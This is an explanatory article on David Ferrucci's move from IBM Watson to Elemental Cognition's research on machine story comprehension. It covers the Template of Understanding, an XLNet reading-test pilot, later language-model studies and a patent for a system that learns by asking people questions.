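# David Ferrucci and Elemental Cognition's early research on machines that understand stories and learn by asking questions

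## Why the builder of Watson turned to children's stories

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who led the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He later founded Elemental Cognition to build software that could read a text, work out what happens in it and why, and discuss it with people. For its early research, the company chose very short stories of the kind teachers give kindergartners and first graders. These seem much easier than the clues Watson could handle, which covered subjects such as cell division and the Book of Job. Ferrucci's reasons for choosing them start with how Watson worked.

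### How Watson answered, and the Toronto mistake

A *Jeopardy!* contestant who buzzes in and gets the clue wrong loses money, so Watson needed both an answer and a good estimate of its chance of being right. It had about three seconds and no internet connection. Ferrucci described the procedure in *David Ferrucci*, an October 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Before the match, the team loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries and other text into memory and used software to mark up the grammar. When a clue came in, Watson analysed its wording in several ways and launched many searches at once, which could return a thousand or more passages. Other programs picked out anything in those passages that could be an answer. Hundreds of small scoring programs then rated each candidate against the evidence, so a thousand candidates and 200 scorers would produce 200,000 scores. A final program, which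 had learned from past questions how much weight to give each scorer, combined the scores into one confidence per candidate and ranked the candidates.

Ferrucci (2016) gave a worked example in slides from May of that year. The clue is that in May 1898 Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India, and Watson has to name the explorer. A scorer that only counts shared keywords gives high marks to a sentence about someone called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal. Other scorers give high marks to a sentence about Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498. One subtracts the years, one looks up where Kappad Beach is, and one matches "landed in" to "arrival in". Watson had to learn to give this second kind of evidence more weight, which it could do without understanding what an explorer is.

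Watson's best-known failure came in the final round of the first match. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport has the name of a World War II hero and whose second largest has the name of a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago. Watson's response was "What is Toronto?????", and the five question marks, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, indicated a substantial lack of confidence. (Every player has to respond in the final round, so Watson couldn't pass. It had bet only $947.)

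Ferrucci explained, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, that category names on the show only weakly suggest the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. His 2016 slides illustrate this with two clues from the category U.S. Cities whose answers are "shuffleboard" and "the Erie Canal". The United States also has several places called Toronto, and the Canadian one has a team in baseball's American League, which made the mistake more likely. Chicago was second on Watson's list.

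Discounting the category was a sound policy on average, so the mistake was less stupid than it looked, and I think that makes it more revealing. But a person who reads this clue sees that the answer must be a city, and then treats "U.S." as a requirement. Watson combined scores without forming an interpretation of the clue that could have made the category a requirement.

Ferrucci had accepted this limit from the start. He had promised a result in three to five years, and he recalled telling people that "we're not going to actually understand language to solve this problem." He also kept researchers off the project if they wanted to imitate human thinking. Later, after talking with Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson beat, he came to suspect that expert players also rely on quick, shallow cues, which would make *Jeopardy!* a poor test of understanding for people too.

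### From IBM to Elemental Cognition

Ferrucci worked on applications of Watson through 2012, joined the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates in 2013, and founded Elemental Cognition in 2015, according to the biography in Danaylov (2019), *Former IBM Watson Team Leader David Ferrucci on AI and Elemental Cognition*. His own account, in Elemental Cognition's *What if computers could understand what they read?*, confirms that he went to Bridgewater first, to apply explainable AI to managing investments and organisations, and launched the company "after several years, and with Bridgewater's support". WIRED magazine's 2020 profile of Ferrucci says he left IBM a year after the match to form Elemental Cognition, which would put the founding in 2012, but it seems to have treated his departure and the founding as one event.

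By 2020, Bridgewater was one of Elemental Cognition's four funders, and the company had its offices on the fund's campus in Westport, Connecticut. Ferrucci was also Bridgewater's director of applied AI while working at his own company, according to his interview in Martin Ford's book, published by Packt.

### Prediction and shared understanding

In his conversation with Fridman, Ferrucci repeatedly distinguished two things that people call intelligence. One is the ability to predict, which means using enough past data to find the function that links inputs to outcomes and getting the next case right. The other is the ability to explain the prediction, so that somebody else can follow the reasoning and take responsibility for acting on it. He called a machine that can only predict an "alien intelligence". His example was the programs that had mastered the board game Go. They had found what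 he called the Go function, but he asked whether a human player could discuss it with them, or get better at Go by trying to.

Ferrucci didn't think explanation always matters. If driverless cars turned out ten times safer than human drivers, he wasn't sure he would care that they couldn't explain their decisions. But he did want explanations for decisions about parole and medical treatment. After his father's cardiac arrest, doctors told him that his father was brain-dead, because patients with the same few features were brain-dead 98% of the time. Ferrucci asked for evidence about his father's brain, didn't get it, and refused to sign the order not to resuscitate. About a day later his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage. The story shows that Ferrucci wanted machines to give reasons that apply to the particular case. It is a weak argument against statistics, since a rule that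 is right 98% of the time should fail one time in fifty, and Ferrucci himself said that only proper studies could show which way of deciding does better.

Fridman objected that human explanations are often just stories that persuade, and may not describe how the person actually decided. Ferrucci largely agreed. He said that even a mathematical proof has to convince other mathematicians before it counts as one. He took this to mean that understanding is partly social, and that people manage it because they interpret the world through the same *frameworks*, which are background assumptions about what sorts of things exist and how they affect one another. For instance, almost anyone considering a political event will ask who the people were, what they wanted and what resources they had.

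Ferrucci gave the example of his daughter, who in first grade had to read a passage saying that water flowing over turbines produces electricity. One of the questions was how electricity is created. She could see that "created" and "produced" meant much the same and could copy out the right words, but she told her father she had no idea what the answer meant. She had no framework for understanding it, and by his account Watson had been in the same position with every clue.

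Ferrucci's optimism rests on the claim that people need a finite number of frameworks to interpret the world, even though its specific facts are effectively endless. He argued that a machine with those frameworks could learn the specifics by reading and by talking to people. The whole programme depends on this claim, and he offered little support for it. When pressed on how many frameworks there are, he said that there are lots, that new ones appear, and that a small set of primitives underlies them. A company can hope to supply those primitives and let the system learn the rest if they are few and general, but it would have to keep adding more indefinitely if every new topic brought its own.

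Ferrucci hoped for a "thought partner", a machine that could read up on a subject, discuss it, and justify its conclusions in terms a person would accept. He suggested testing such a machine by whether it can teach you something you didn't understand before. He guessed that AI with general human ability was closer to twenty years away than ten.

### Two traditions and their weaknesses

Ferrucci wanted to build such a partner by combining two ways of getting knowledge into a computer. The notes to an earlier interview, TWIML AI's *Are We Being Honest About How Difficult AI Really Is?* (2019), mention his case for hybrid systems. The 2016 slides compare the two methods on a deliberately trivial problem, deciding whether to wear galoshes on the way to lunch.

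In the first method, people write the knowledge down as logic. Ferrucci's example, a program that recommends galoshes, needed ten statements, including that a surface is wet if it is raining and nothing covers the surface, and that people wear galoshes when walking on wet surfaces. From these the program can work out which facts are missing. It asks whether it is raining and whether the path is covered, then recommends galoshes and can explain why, down to the fact that galoshes protect shoes. But a path can stay wet after the rain stops, so the theory must also include drying times, temperature, humidity and the dips in the pavement where puddles form. Ferrucci judged this approach expensive, narrow and brittle, though its conclusions can be inspected.

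The second method gives a learning program a table of past days, recording whether it rained and whether galoshes turned out to be a good idea, and the program finds the pattern. This takes much less human effort, and adding columns is easy. Ferrucci's satirical version includes shoe size, the type of tree nearby and whether the Red Sox won. The program may then be right more than 60% of the time, but the only explanation it can give is a correlation.

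Researchers in the first tradition had long worked on story understanding. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, at Yale, proposed that readers fill the gaps in a story from scripts (stock sequences of events, such as those in a restaurant meal) and from knowledge of people's plans and goals. Patrick Winston's Genesis system at MIT used hand-written common-sense rules to connect the events in short plot summaries, including one of *Macbeth*, and to find themes such as revenge. Learning Reader, which Kenneth Forbus and colleagues at Northwestern University described in 2007, came closest to what Ferrucci had in mind. It read simplified English, stored what it read as logical statements, and afterwards generated questions about the material and tried to answer them. All three depended on knowledge that people had entered by hand, so they all faced the galoshes problem.

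By 2019 the second tradition mainly meant the *language model*, a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text to predict words and can then answer questions or continue a text. Researchers commonly trained the model further on a smaller set of examples for one task, a step called *fine-tuning*, and then compared systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a post for Elemental Cognition, Ferrucci called such systems "super-parrots". His objection was that writers leave out whatever their readers already know. A model can learn from text that "bowl" often appears near "kitchen", but people seldom write that bowls have raised edges or that a hungry person goes to the kitchen to find food. He gave the example of a woman who moves a glass of water out of the way of an incoming pot roast, and doubted that a machine could learn to explain her action just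 by guessing which words come next.

He was right to stop short of calling it impossible, because language models a few years newer can explain the pot roast without difficulty. Ferrucci's tone had changed by 2024, when he spoke in Life Stories' *Dave Ferrucci Interview* of their "incredible language abilities" but still wanted a separate logical component for exact reasoning. Only the part of his objection about inspection still holds, because a fluent explanation doesn't by itself show what produced the answer.

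In 2019, Ferrucci planned to let neural networks find patterns and make guesses, then tie the guesses to explicit logical structures that a person could read and correct. He didn't think the system could learn the necessary kind of conversation from data alone, because he doubted that enough records exist of people reasoning well together. It would have to start by asking people questions. He described the idea to O'Reilly as training a machine the way you'd train a new colleague, who reads the material, builds a model of it and keeps asking an expert questions. CLARA, the company's question-asking reader, and Braid, its logical reasoner, came out of this plan.

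### Why stories for small children

A slide in the 2016 deck describes "a giant step back in order to leap forward", with a reading test as evidence. Ferrucci's team tested a question-answering system on about 700 stories and passages written for children from kindergarten to third grade, with multiple-choice questions. The system relied on linguistic patterns, much like the language technology of the day.

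| School grade | Questions | Score from guessing | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 218 | 50.0% | 93.6% |
| Grade 1 | 321 | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Grade 2 | 334 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Grade 3 | 310 | 33.3% | 39% |

Some of the first drop comes from the change in the odds of guessing right, but the margin over guessing keeps shrinking, from about 44 points to about 6. Ferrucci compared these results with Watson's accuracy of nearly 80% on *Jeopardy!*. His explanation was that kindergarten questions mostly ask for facts stated in the passage, so matching words is enough, while later questions increasingly have no matching text nearby or anywhere on the internet. One second-grade item quotes a passage saying that the crayons sold each year in the United States would circle the earth four times, and asks why the author included this. The answer is to show how popular crayons are. The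 slides don't describe the system in any detail, so the figures don't show how well a better one would have done in 2016. They do support the narrower point that a question's difficulty for a machine had little to do with how scholarly its subject was.

Simple stories also expose a machine's failures of understanding. A specialist text requires both knowing the subject and following what is going on. A children's story requires little specialist knowledge, but it still depends on knowledge so ordinary that nobody writes it down. In *Why is AI so confused by language?* (2020), Ferrucci works through a kindergarten story in which Enzo and Mia are running a race. Enzo falls and hurts his knee. Mia, almost at the finish line and wanting to win, stops and runs back to help him up. Without being told, readers know that Mia was ahead of Enzo, that she had to go back because you can't help someone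 up from a distance, and that people generally want to help their friends. They conclude that she is kind, and they assume that the race is outdoors, or possibly in a gym, but surely not in a kitchen, although the story doesn't say so.

Readers also agree with each other, which matters if you want to mark a machine right or wrong. Ferrucci's team took a first-grade story in which Fernando and Zoey buy mint plants. Fernando's thrives near a sunny window, but Zoey's gets brown leaves in her bedroom. Fernando tells her it needs more light, and she moves it to a sunny window. The team cut the ending off after the word "Soon" and asked online workers to finish the sentence. Their wording varied, but the idea was substantially the same and close to the author's own ending, in which both plants look green and healthy. The team then gave the same text to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, 15 times.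 A few of its endings were close to the human ones, but in another, a second plant had gone missing from the bedroom.

With one story and 15 tries, the test is only an illustration, and GPT-2 had no special training for it. Still, Ferrucci's diagnosis applied beyond GPT-2. In his view, the workers agreed because each had built much the same mental model of the situation, and GPT-2 had built none. This gave the company a definite goal, provided it could say what such a model has to contain. In the spring of 2020, *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) proposed an answer for stories, called a Template of Understanding.

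## What a story reader must know, and why existing tests were faulted

By 2020, language models were matching or beating people on several reading benchmarks and still making baffling mistakes. Most researchers responded by building harder benchmarks. Dunietz and colleagues, who included Ferrucci, thought this was the wrong response. They compared it to training as a sprinter by "glancing around the gym and adopting any exercises that look hard." Their argument goes roughly like this:

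1. Nobody needs a machine that answers test questions. A reading test is useful only if it tells you whether a system could do some real job, such as helping a person work out whether they have a legal case.
2. Each job depends on particular *content*, meaning the information that a text expresses, implies or relies on. The people who build datasets rarely start by listing that content. They look for questions that current systems find hard.
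3. Question writers prefer questions that people find interesting. They don't think to ask about things that seem obvious to them, even when a reader who missed those things would be lost.
4. So a system can get a high score although nobody has checked most of what it would need to know.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about obvious facts, which is convincing. No teacher would ask whether Enzo and Mia's race took place in a kitchen. But the argument shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee understanding. A model might have learned the untested facts anyway, so the authors also needed an experiment.

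### Four ways to build a reading test

Dataset builders most commonly got questions by paying people online to write them. The builders of SQuAD, a widely used dataset, showed workers one good and one bad example and encouraged them to use their own wording. With so little guidance, people tend to write simple questions that a system can answer by matching words. Later builders added complications. Workers wrote questions that require chaining several facts together for HotpotQA, and questions that require arithmetic for DROP. NarrativeQA's workers saw only a second text about the same events, so they couldn't reuse the first one's phrasing. Dunietz and colleagues accepted that some of these harder questions are useful, but saw no assurance that they are the ones an application needs answered.

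Other test builders collected questions that people had asked on search engines (BoolQ and MS MARCO) or a Reddit forum (ELI5), then looked for documents containing the answers. This is a good way to test a search engine, but it tests little of a reader's understanding, because each question was asked before the document was chosen and has nothing to do with most of it.

RACE, a dataset of English exams for Chinese school students, is one of the datasets that take their questions from tests written for people, and examiners leave out whatever any pupil would know. Other datasets use programs to generate the questions. One program hid names in summaries of news articles. Another, used for the bAbI dataset, simulated characters moving around and generated questions about where they were. The authors thought a program could produce an excellent test if given the right content to ask about, and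 they considered bAbI the closest to their own proposal, though its texts were unrealistically simple.

One RACE story makes the complaint easier to judge. Mr. Green is driving around looking for the Sun Hotel and asks an old man for directions. The old man offers to show him the way and gets in. Twelve miles later, he has Mr. Green stop at a small house, which is the old man's own, and tells him to go back nine miles to the hotel. One of RACE's five questions about the story asks why the old man didn't stop Mr. Green when they passed the hotel. You can't answer it properly without realizing that the old man tricked Mr. Green into driving him home.

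The exam does test understanding, but its questions don't cover enough of the story. None is about who was in the car at each point, or why a stranger to the area wouldn't notice that he was going the wrong way. Dunietz and colleagues wanted questions about all of this.

### The template's four parts

Their alternative was to decide what a reader should know before writing any questions. The Template of Understanding is a set of general questions to fill in with the people, things and events of a particular story:

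- Spatial: where everything is over the course of the story, how it is positioned, and where events take place.
- Temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts.
- Causal: how events and states lead mechanically to other events and states.
- Motivational: how the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions.

The four parts come from psychological research in the 1990s on what people keep track of when they read stories. Schank and Abelson's work also supported including causes and goals. The template is meant as a minimum and leaves out, for example, a story's message and its resemblance to other stories.

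The researchers preferred fiction for testing because a system can't look up what happens in a made-up story. They expected the same four questions to matter in practical work, and illustrated this with an invented legal case. A hunter follows a deer onto private land, steps on an old stone wall that crumbles, and breaks his wrist. He wants $10,000 not to sue. Anyone advising the landowner has to know where the hunter was standing, how long the wall had been in bad repair, and why he might claim not to have seen the boundary sign. The example is persuasive, but nobody built the legal tool and checked whether systems that do better on the template also give better advice. This is a real gap because the whole argument started from usefulness.

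### Rover and the rain

To turn the template into a test, a trained person writes a Record of Understanding, which gives the answers for one story in plain English. In the paper's example, it is raining, and Rover the dog runs out of the door when Allie arrives. He barks when he feels the rain, then runs straight back inside. The spatial part of the record places Rover in the yard from when he runs out until he runs back in. The temporal part includes the unstated fact that it is still raining at the end.

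"Why" questions are harder because people accept many kinds of answer to them. Dunietz and colleagues dealt with this by treating every such question as a contrast, so "Why did Rover run inside?" becomes "Why did Rover run inside, rather than staying where he was?" The answer depends on the alternative. Asking why John is walking carefully rather than staying put and asking why he is walking carefully rather than normally will get answers with little in common.

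The answer takes the form of a *causal chain*, a series of linked steps that follows two worlds side by side: the one in the story and one in which things went differently. For Rover it looks like this:

| If Rover runs inside | If he stays put | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He will be inside | He will be outside | He is outside now, and running to a place results in being there |
| He won't get rained on | He will get rained on | It is raining, and rain tends to fall on things that are outside |
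| He gets the outcome he prefers | He doesn't | Most dogs prefer not to get rained on |

This chain runs forward through the consequences Rover expects and ends in a preference, as chains about motives always do. A chain about physical causes runs back from the outcome instead. In the story of Fernando and Zoey, her plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light rather than lots. GPT-2's odder endings to that story included "fertilizer is visible in the window" and "she finds something, not pleasant". Both are passable English, but neither is about a plant recovering because it now gets more light.

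The right-hand column of the table makes the explanation recursive. Each link needs its own explanation, which draws on facts of the story (it is raining) and general knowledge (what most dogs prefer), and the facts may need explaining in turn. This process has no natural stopping point, so one person might be satisfied that dogs dislike rain, while another adds that this is because they dislike getting wet. The authors suggested having several people write records for the same story, merging them, and weighting each fact by how many people had included it.

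Five annotators tried the writing process on 12 stories. They placed things more consistently if they first sketched each scene. Their explanations of causes and motives agreed surprisingly well in substance, and their general rules had a similar level of detail. However, they divided the chains of explanation into different steps and sometimes left out rules that seemed self-evident. The authors reported these as first impressions and gave no agreement figures.

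### The XLNet pilot

For their experiment, Dunietz and colleagues used the first two narrative stories in RACE's development set, including the one about Mr. Green. One annotator drafted a record for each story and wrote a question for every statement in the record. Several colleagues then helped write wrong answers that a system relying on surface wording might choose. Some differed from the right answer by a small change that altered the meaning. Others reused phrases from the story or phrases that often occur alongside the words in the question.

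Each question also had at least one reworded version, giving 201 questions in 98 groups. A group counted as correct only if every version was answered correctly. This was meant to imitate a suspicious examiner who repeats a question in different words.

The system was XLNet, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, it scored 81.75% on RACE's own questions, within five points of the best single model at the time. Two colleagues with non-technical degrees took the new test for comparison. The table's last column shows the share of the gap between guessing and human performance that XLNet closed. For all questions, that is (37 − 15) / (96 − 15).

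| | XLNet | Guessing | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37% | 15% | 96% | 27% |
| Where and when | 33% | 20% | 93% | 18% |
| Causes and motives | 38% | 13% | 97% | 30% |
| Groups of reworded questions | 20% | 4% | 93% | 18% |

XLNet had more trouble with where and when things happened than with why, which isn't what most people would expect. (A summary on Elemental Cognition's website gave its result as 20% of the questions, but 20% is the score for groups.)

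The paper called XLNet brittle because its score fell from 37% to 20% when it had to get every version of a question right, while the human score fell only from 96% to 93%. That comparison is slightly unfair, since people who get 96% of questions right have little room to be inconsistent. A better measure is how often a correct answer survived rewording. Nearly all the groups of reworded questions were pairs, so dividing 20 by 37 gives a rough estimate of 54% for XLNet, against about 97% for people. XLNet looks brittle on this measure too, although some of the paired questions weren't very close in meaning. For example, one question asks what actually happened when the two men drove together, and its partner asks how the man's directions turned out, with four answers that differ only in who directed whom to whose destination.

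The fall from 81.75% to 37% is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. RACE questions have four options, while the new ones had 5.1 on average. The team split questions with more than four options into sub-questions, and XLNet had to answer every sub-question correctly. The new wrong answers were also designed to mislead. Some of the fall may therefore come from the format and the misleading answers rather than the content the template added. Testing XLNet on the original RACE questions with equally misleading wrong answers would have helped separate these effects, but the team didn't report such a test.

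The sample was also very small. The 201 questions all concern two stories, the human score comes from two people who worked with the authors, and the authors tested only one model. They argued that the other leading systems were pre-trained language models of the same kind and would do no better, which was a reasonable guess in the spring of 2020.

They called their own multiple-choice format "questionable as a measure of comprehension", partly because systems sometimes do well on such tests without seeing the passage. This would have been a serious problem if XLNet had passed, but it failed, so the format's weakness mostly strengthens their case, apart from the traps. The pilot is good evidence that XLNet hadn't understood these two stories, and weaker evidence about other systems of the time.

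### The case for asking many kinds of question

Some critics of the benchmarks did not want to begin with a list of content. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) agreed that nobody had systematically defined reading comprehension. But they defended question answering as a way to measure it, provided the questions are varied enough to go beyond who did what to whom in a single sentence. They were mainly concerned that surface cues let a model skip the intended reasoning, and they reviewed ways to reduce this problem.

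Dunietz and colleagues also used questions, so the disagreement is about how to choose them. They thought that measures of difficult reasoning and language were useful for finding out why a system fails, but shouldn't serve as the main score. The case for variety is that nobody knows in advance everything a reader needs, so a fixed template will miss things, such as the story's message. Supporters of the template can reply that you could keep adding kinds of question and still never ask who was in the car. The two approaches seem compatible, since a test could cover the template first and then add varied questions, but the template is the better way to make sure the test covers obvious facts.

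Dunietz made the argument to a wider audience in July 2020, in the MIT Technology Review article *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*. He credited Ferrucci with the template and complained about "leaderboard-chasing", in which researchers tweak a model to gain a point or two on the latest dataset and then publish. He wrote that a researcher could usually stump the best reading systems within a few tries by asking questions that tested their understanding of the world. His example was OpenAI's new language model, GPT-3, which could respond to such questions with nonsense about "cycloptic blades of grass".

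### How later models answer questions about stories

GPT-3 could already read better than that example suggests. *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss, 2021) tested it on a news report that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had proposed in 1976 as a target for machine understanding. In the report, robbers push a furniture salesman down a lift shaft and try to crush him with the lift. The best version of GPT-3 got up to 21 of McCarthy's 25 questions right, though the grading was loose and several answers were arguable. It could explain why the salesman handed over the money, but it often failed when a question required arithmetic or several steps of reasoning.

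By 2024 the XLNet scores were out of date. In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) compared GPT-4 with people on 11 short stories from a medical test. The test's publishers keep it out of public view, so the stories were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 96.6% on yes-or-no questions, against 93% for people. It gave no wrong answers, but six of its 88 answers were indefinite, and the researchers gave those half marks. With no marks for them, it tied with people. On questions about things the stories only implied, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 90.5%.

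Models of that generation had more trouble with causes when a story contradicted ordinary experience. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used stories such as one in which a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. When asked whether one event in such a story led to another, GPT-4o tended to answer from its general knowledge and ignore the text. It also did worse when the story mentioned effects before their causes. Both problems largely went away when the researchers had GPT-4o write out the whole chain of causes and then answer from that chain alone. They came back when the researchers gave it the story along with the chain. This gives some support to Ferrucci's view that an explicit model of a story is worth having, although here a language model built it.

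Results on motives have improved quickly. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 questions about what people in 200 new scenarios want and would do. GPT-4o scored highest of 29 models, at 81%, while human annotators agreed with the set answers 93% of the time. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o at at least one part of understanding motives, tracking a character's false beliefs. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which the reader knows where an object is but a character doesn't. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the place where the character would expect to find it, while GPT-4o was erratic. Human adults in the original study had let their own knowledge of the true location affect their estimates.

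That story comes from a study published in 2007, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it. To avoid this problem, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of the small alterations that had caused GPT-3 to make mistakes. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, were more robust than models without that training. The researchers attributed this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and saw no sign of a fundamentally new ability.

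Rewording a question still causes models to make some errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, mostly open ones from 2024 or earlier, on five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including RACE. The models kept roughly the same ranking, but their scores dropped significantly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies a stricter test to factual questions, counting a failure if any of several rewordings produces a wrong answer. Larger models fail less often on a single rewording but still have a noticeable failure rate on this test.

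A Record of Understanding must also be complete, and models from 2025 were much weaker at this. In *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled characters' beliefs with 93% accuracy on a set of 21 stories. When it had to extract the beliefs from the stories itself, it scored only 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and mistakes. *MultivationBench* (2026) found something similar for motives in stories told with pictures and text. Models often named plausible motives but left some out.

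Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 201 questions with a newer model. A current model would almost certainly do far better than XLNet, but its score would be hard to trust because the RACE stories have been public since 2017 and the questions since 2020. A fair rerun would need new stories and newly written records for them.

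## How the system was designed to learn by asking people

The Template of Understanding lists what a reader should know about a story, but not how a machine would learn it. Elemental Cognition had started with the second problem. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ferrucci imagined a machine that stops while reading and tells its user that it can guess the next word but doesn't understand why the guess fits. The user explains, and the machine reuses the explanation when it next reads. He thought people were needed only because he wanted a machine that reasons in terms they share.

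The company filed its first patent application for a machine of this kind in June 2016 and a group of related applications in March 2017. One of these, *Architecture and Processes for Computer Learning and Understanding* (Ferrucci, Barborak and colleagues, 2020), describes the whole design. It reports no tests, and its sample conversations are only illustrations.

The system reads a story and builds a *story model*, a structured representation that includes facts the text doesn't state. It compares this with its *current world model*, a growing store of general beliefs that it keeps from one story to the next. Where the two don't fit, or where its confidence is low, it asks questions of people who have read the same story. It uses their answers to update both models. The system repeats the comparison until its confidence passes a set threshold, then moves on to other stories, which get harder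 over time.

### From a sentence to a restaurant

One of the patent's stories has seven short sentences. Ava walks in, and Ben shows her to a table and gives her a menu. She orders spaghetti, he brings the food, and she eats and leaves. The story never mentions a restaurant, and nobody pays.

The system first works out the grammar of each sentence, labels the people and things in it, and links words that refer to the same thing, such as "food" and "spaghetti". If the grammar allows two readings, the system keeps both. For example, "it" could refer to either animal in "The cat caught the mouse because it was clever".

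Next it translates the sentences into a small set of basic meaning units, which the inventors call generative semantic primitives. These cover concepts such as time, space, cause, belief and intention, and each has slots to fill. An action has slots for who does it and for what is true before and after. A belief has slots for who holds it, what they believe and how strongly. One unit can fill a slot in another, so "The girl asked her mother for a bike" becomes a communication whose message is the goal of possessing a bike.

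The last step uses *frames*, which are stored groups of propositions that tend to be true together in one kind of situation. The patent's restaurant frame lists ten usual events, from the customer coming in to the customer leaving. Here is how the system would represent one sentence at each level:

| Level | "Ben brought the food to Ava" |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "Bring" is the verb, Ben the subject, the food the object and Ava the recipient |
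| Meaning units | Ben performs an action, and afterwards Ava has the food |
| Frame | A waiter brings a customer a meal |

The middle row would be the same for "Ava got the food from Ben", because meaning units are meant to capture what happened regardless of the wording. At the frame level, the system tries different matches and finds that Ben fits better as the waiter than as the customer. It can then predict what the story leaves out, including that Ben brought the bill and Ava paid it. The system scores a set of frames higher if a few of them account for much of the story, and lower if their predictions contradict other beliefs about it.

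Readings at different levels affect each other, so the system needs a way to weigh them together. In one version of the design, it builds several possible worlds, each a set of beliefs that it treats as true. The probability of a belief is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds that contain it. The inventors use a story that begins with a bat flying toward a boy called Billy. The system might assign an 80% probability to the bat being an animal and 20% to it being a baseball bat. If it is an animal, there is a 99% chance that it is flying by itself, so the worlds with a live, flying bat have a combined probability of 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. But Billy then runs as fast as he can and makes it "home safe". A single baseball frame would account for all of this, so under the scoring rule the later sentences should be able to overturn the first guess.

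All of this requires a good supply of frames. The patent suggests starting with VerbNet, a hand-made library of verbs, perhaps by importing the hundred verbs that children learn first. According to the patent, hand-made resources don't scale, so the system must get the rest from large collections of text and from people. An example in the patent shows why text statistics weren't enough. Given "Dave eat food", the program that looks for related statements returns "Dave gain weight" with a score of 4, then "Dave lose weight" and "Dave take criticism" with 3 each. These are things written about people who eat, but someone still has to tell the system which of them eating tends to cause.

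### Turning doubts into questions

The system asks a question mainly when part of the story model is missing, when its confidence in some part is low, or when it can't answer a comprehension question that came with the story. For example, if it finds several senses of "bring" plausible, it shows a user the sentence about Ben and the food and asks which of three definitions fits best: to take something or somebody along, to cause a condition, or to present something legally. The user can also ask for other options, reply that the story doesn't specify, or skip the question.

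If the user picks the first definition, the system asks whether "bring" describes an action that changes something. If the user says "yes", it asks what changed and offers five possibilities, including that Ava has the food. The answer fills the "after" slot in the story model. The system can then try to generalise by asking whether Ava paid because she is the customer, whether customers always eat spaghetti, and whether customers always pay the bill. The inventors expect the answers "yes", "no" and "yes", which would turn a guess about Ava into a general rule about customers.

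The last "yes" is wrong. Elsewhere in the patent, a birthday frame includes guests who don't pay for their meals. The design can handle this exception because it assigns probabilities to beliefs and lets a more specific frame override a general one. But someone has to tell the system about the exception, and a user answering a quick question about restaurants is unlikely to think of birthdays.

The questions come from templates that turn the system's internal statements into ordinary English. The system discards unlikely interpretations so that it doesn't ask foolish questions, and it can rank its questions by how useful the answers would be. It can also list the multiple-choice answers in order of its confidence in them. This ordering may be a mistake, because people who are unsure could choose the first option and confirm the answer the system already rated most likely.

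A single user would soon tire of this, so Ferrucci and colleagues arranged the questions in a tree. For "A big raindrop fell on Chloe's face", the system first asks what "fell" means. If most people choose falling under gravity, it then asks where the raindrop was before and where it was after. Neither question depends on the other, so the system can send them to two groups at once. If people had chosen "suffer defeat", it would have asked who lost and how. The patent *Architecture and Processes for Computer Learning and Understanding* (Ferrucci, Barborak and colleagues, 2019) covers this way of splitting up a conversation, including the use of people's profiles to decide who gets which question. A profile might give a person's reading level, which the system would match to the difficulty of the text.

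The race story shows how an answer about one story could help with another. (The patent's version has Zoe where Ferrucci's later telling has Mia.) The system already has a sentence in which Chloe slipped and fell in the mud. When it reads "Enzo fell", it asks one group of people whether "fell" has the same sense in both sentences. It asks another group whether Enzo is also on the ground and in the mud, and they reply that he is on the ground but not in the mud. The system then asks whether everyone who falls ends up on the ground, and when a person who falls ends up in mud. Comparing the two cases helps it separate what falling always involves from what happened to Chloe, which it couldn't do from either sentence alone.

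The system can build a frame for races in much the same way. It asks which things usually belong to a race, who in the story plays each part, and which actions are typical. The actions to choose from include participants falling. Readers know that Enzo's fall matters because runners usually stay on their feet, but the system can't learn that from a single race.

### When the system should stop asking

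The patent leaves the confidence threshold adjustable. The threshold is a weak point because the confidence score mostly measures how well the story fits the system's existing beliefs, so a misreading that fits them well could pass. The inventors note that a hotel frame would also suit a story with a menu, food and tables. Their system would ask about such close alternatives, but it can't ask about a possibility it has no frame for.

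They also describe a better rule, which is to set a target score on comprehension questions. If the system answers 60% correctly and the target is 70%, it keeps asking people for help until it reaches 70%. New beliefs count as useful if they raise the score and count for little otherwise. The stopping point then depends on an external test rather than the system's assessment of its own understanding, although Dunietz and colleagues later argued that such questions tend to skip whatever people find obvious.

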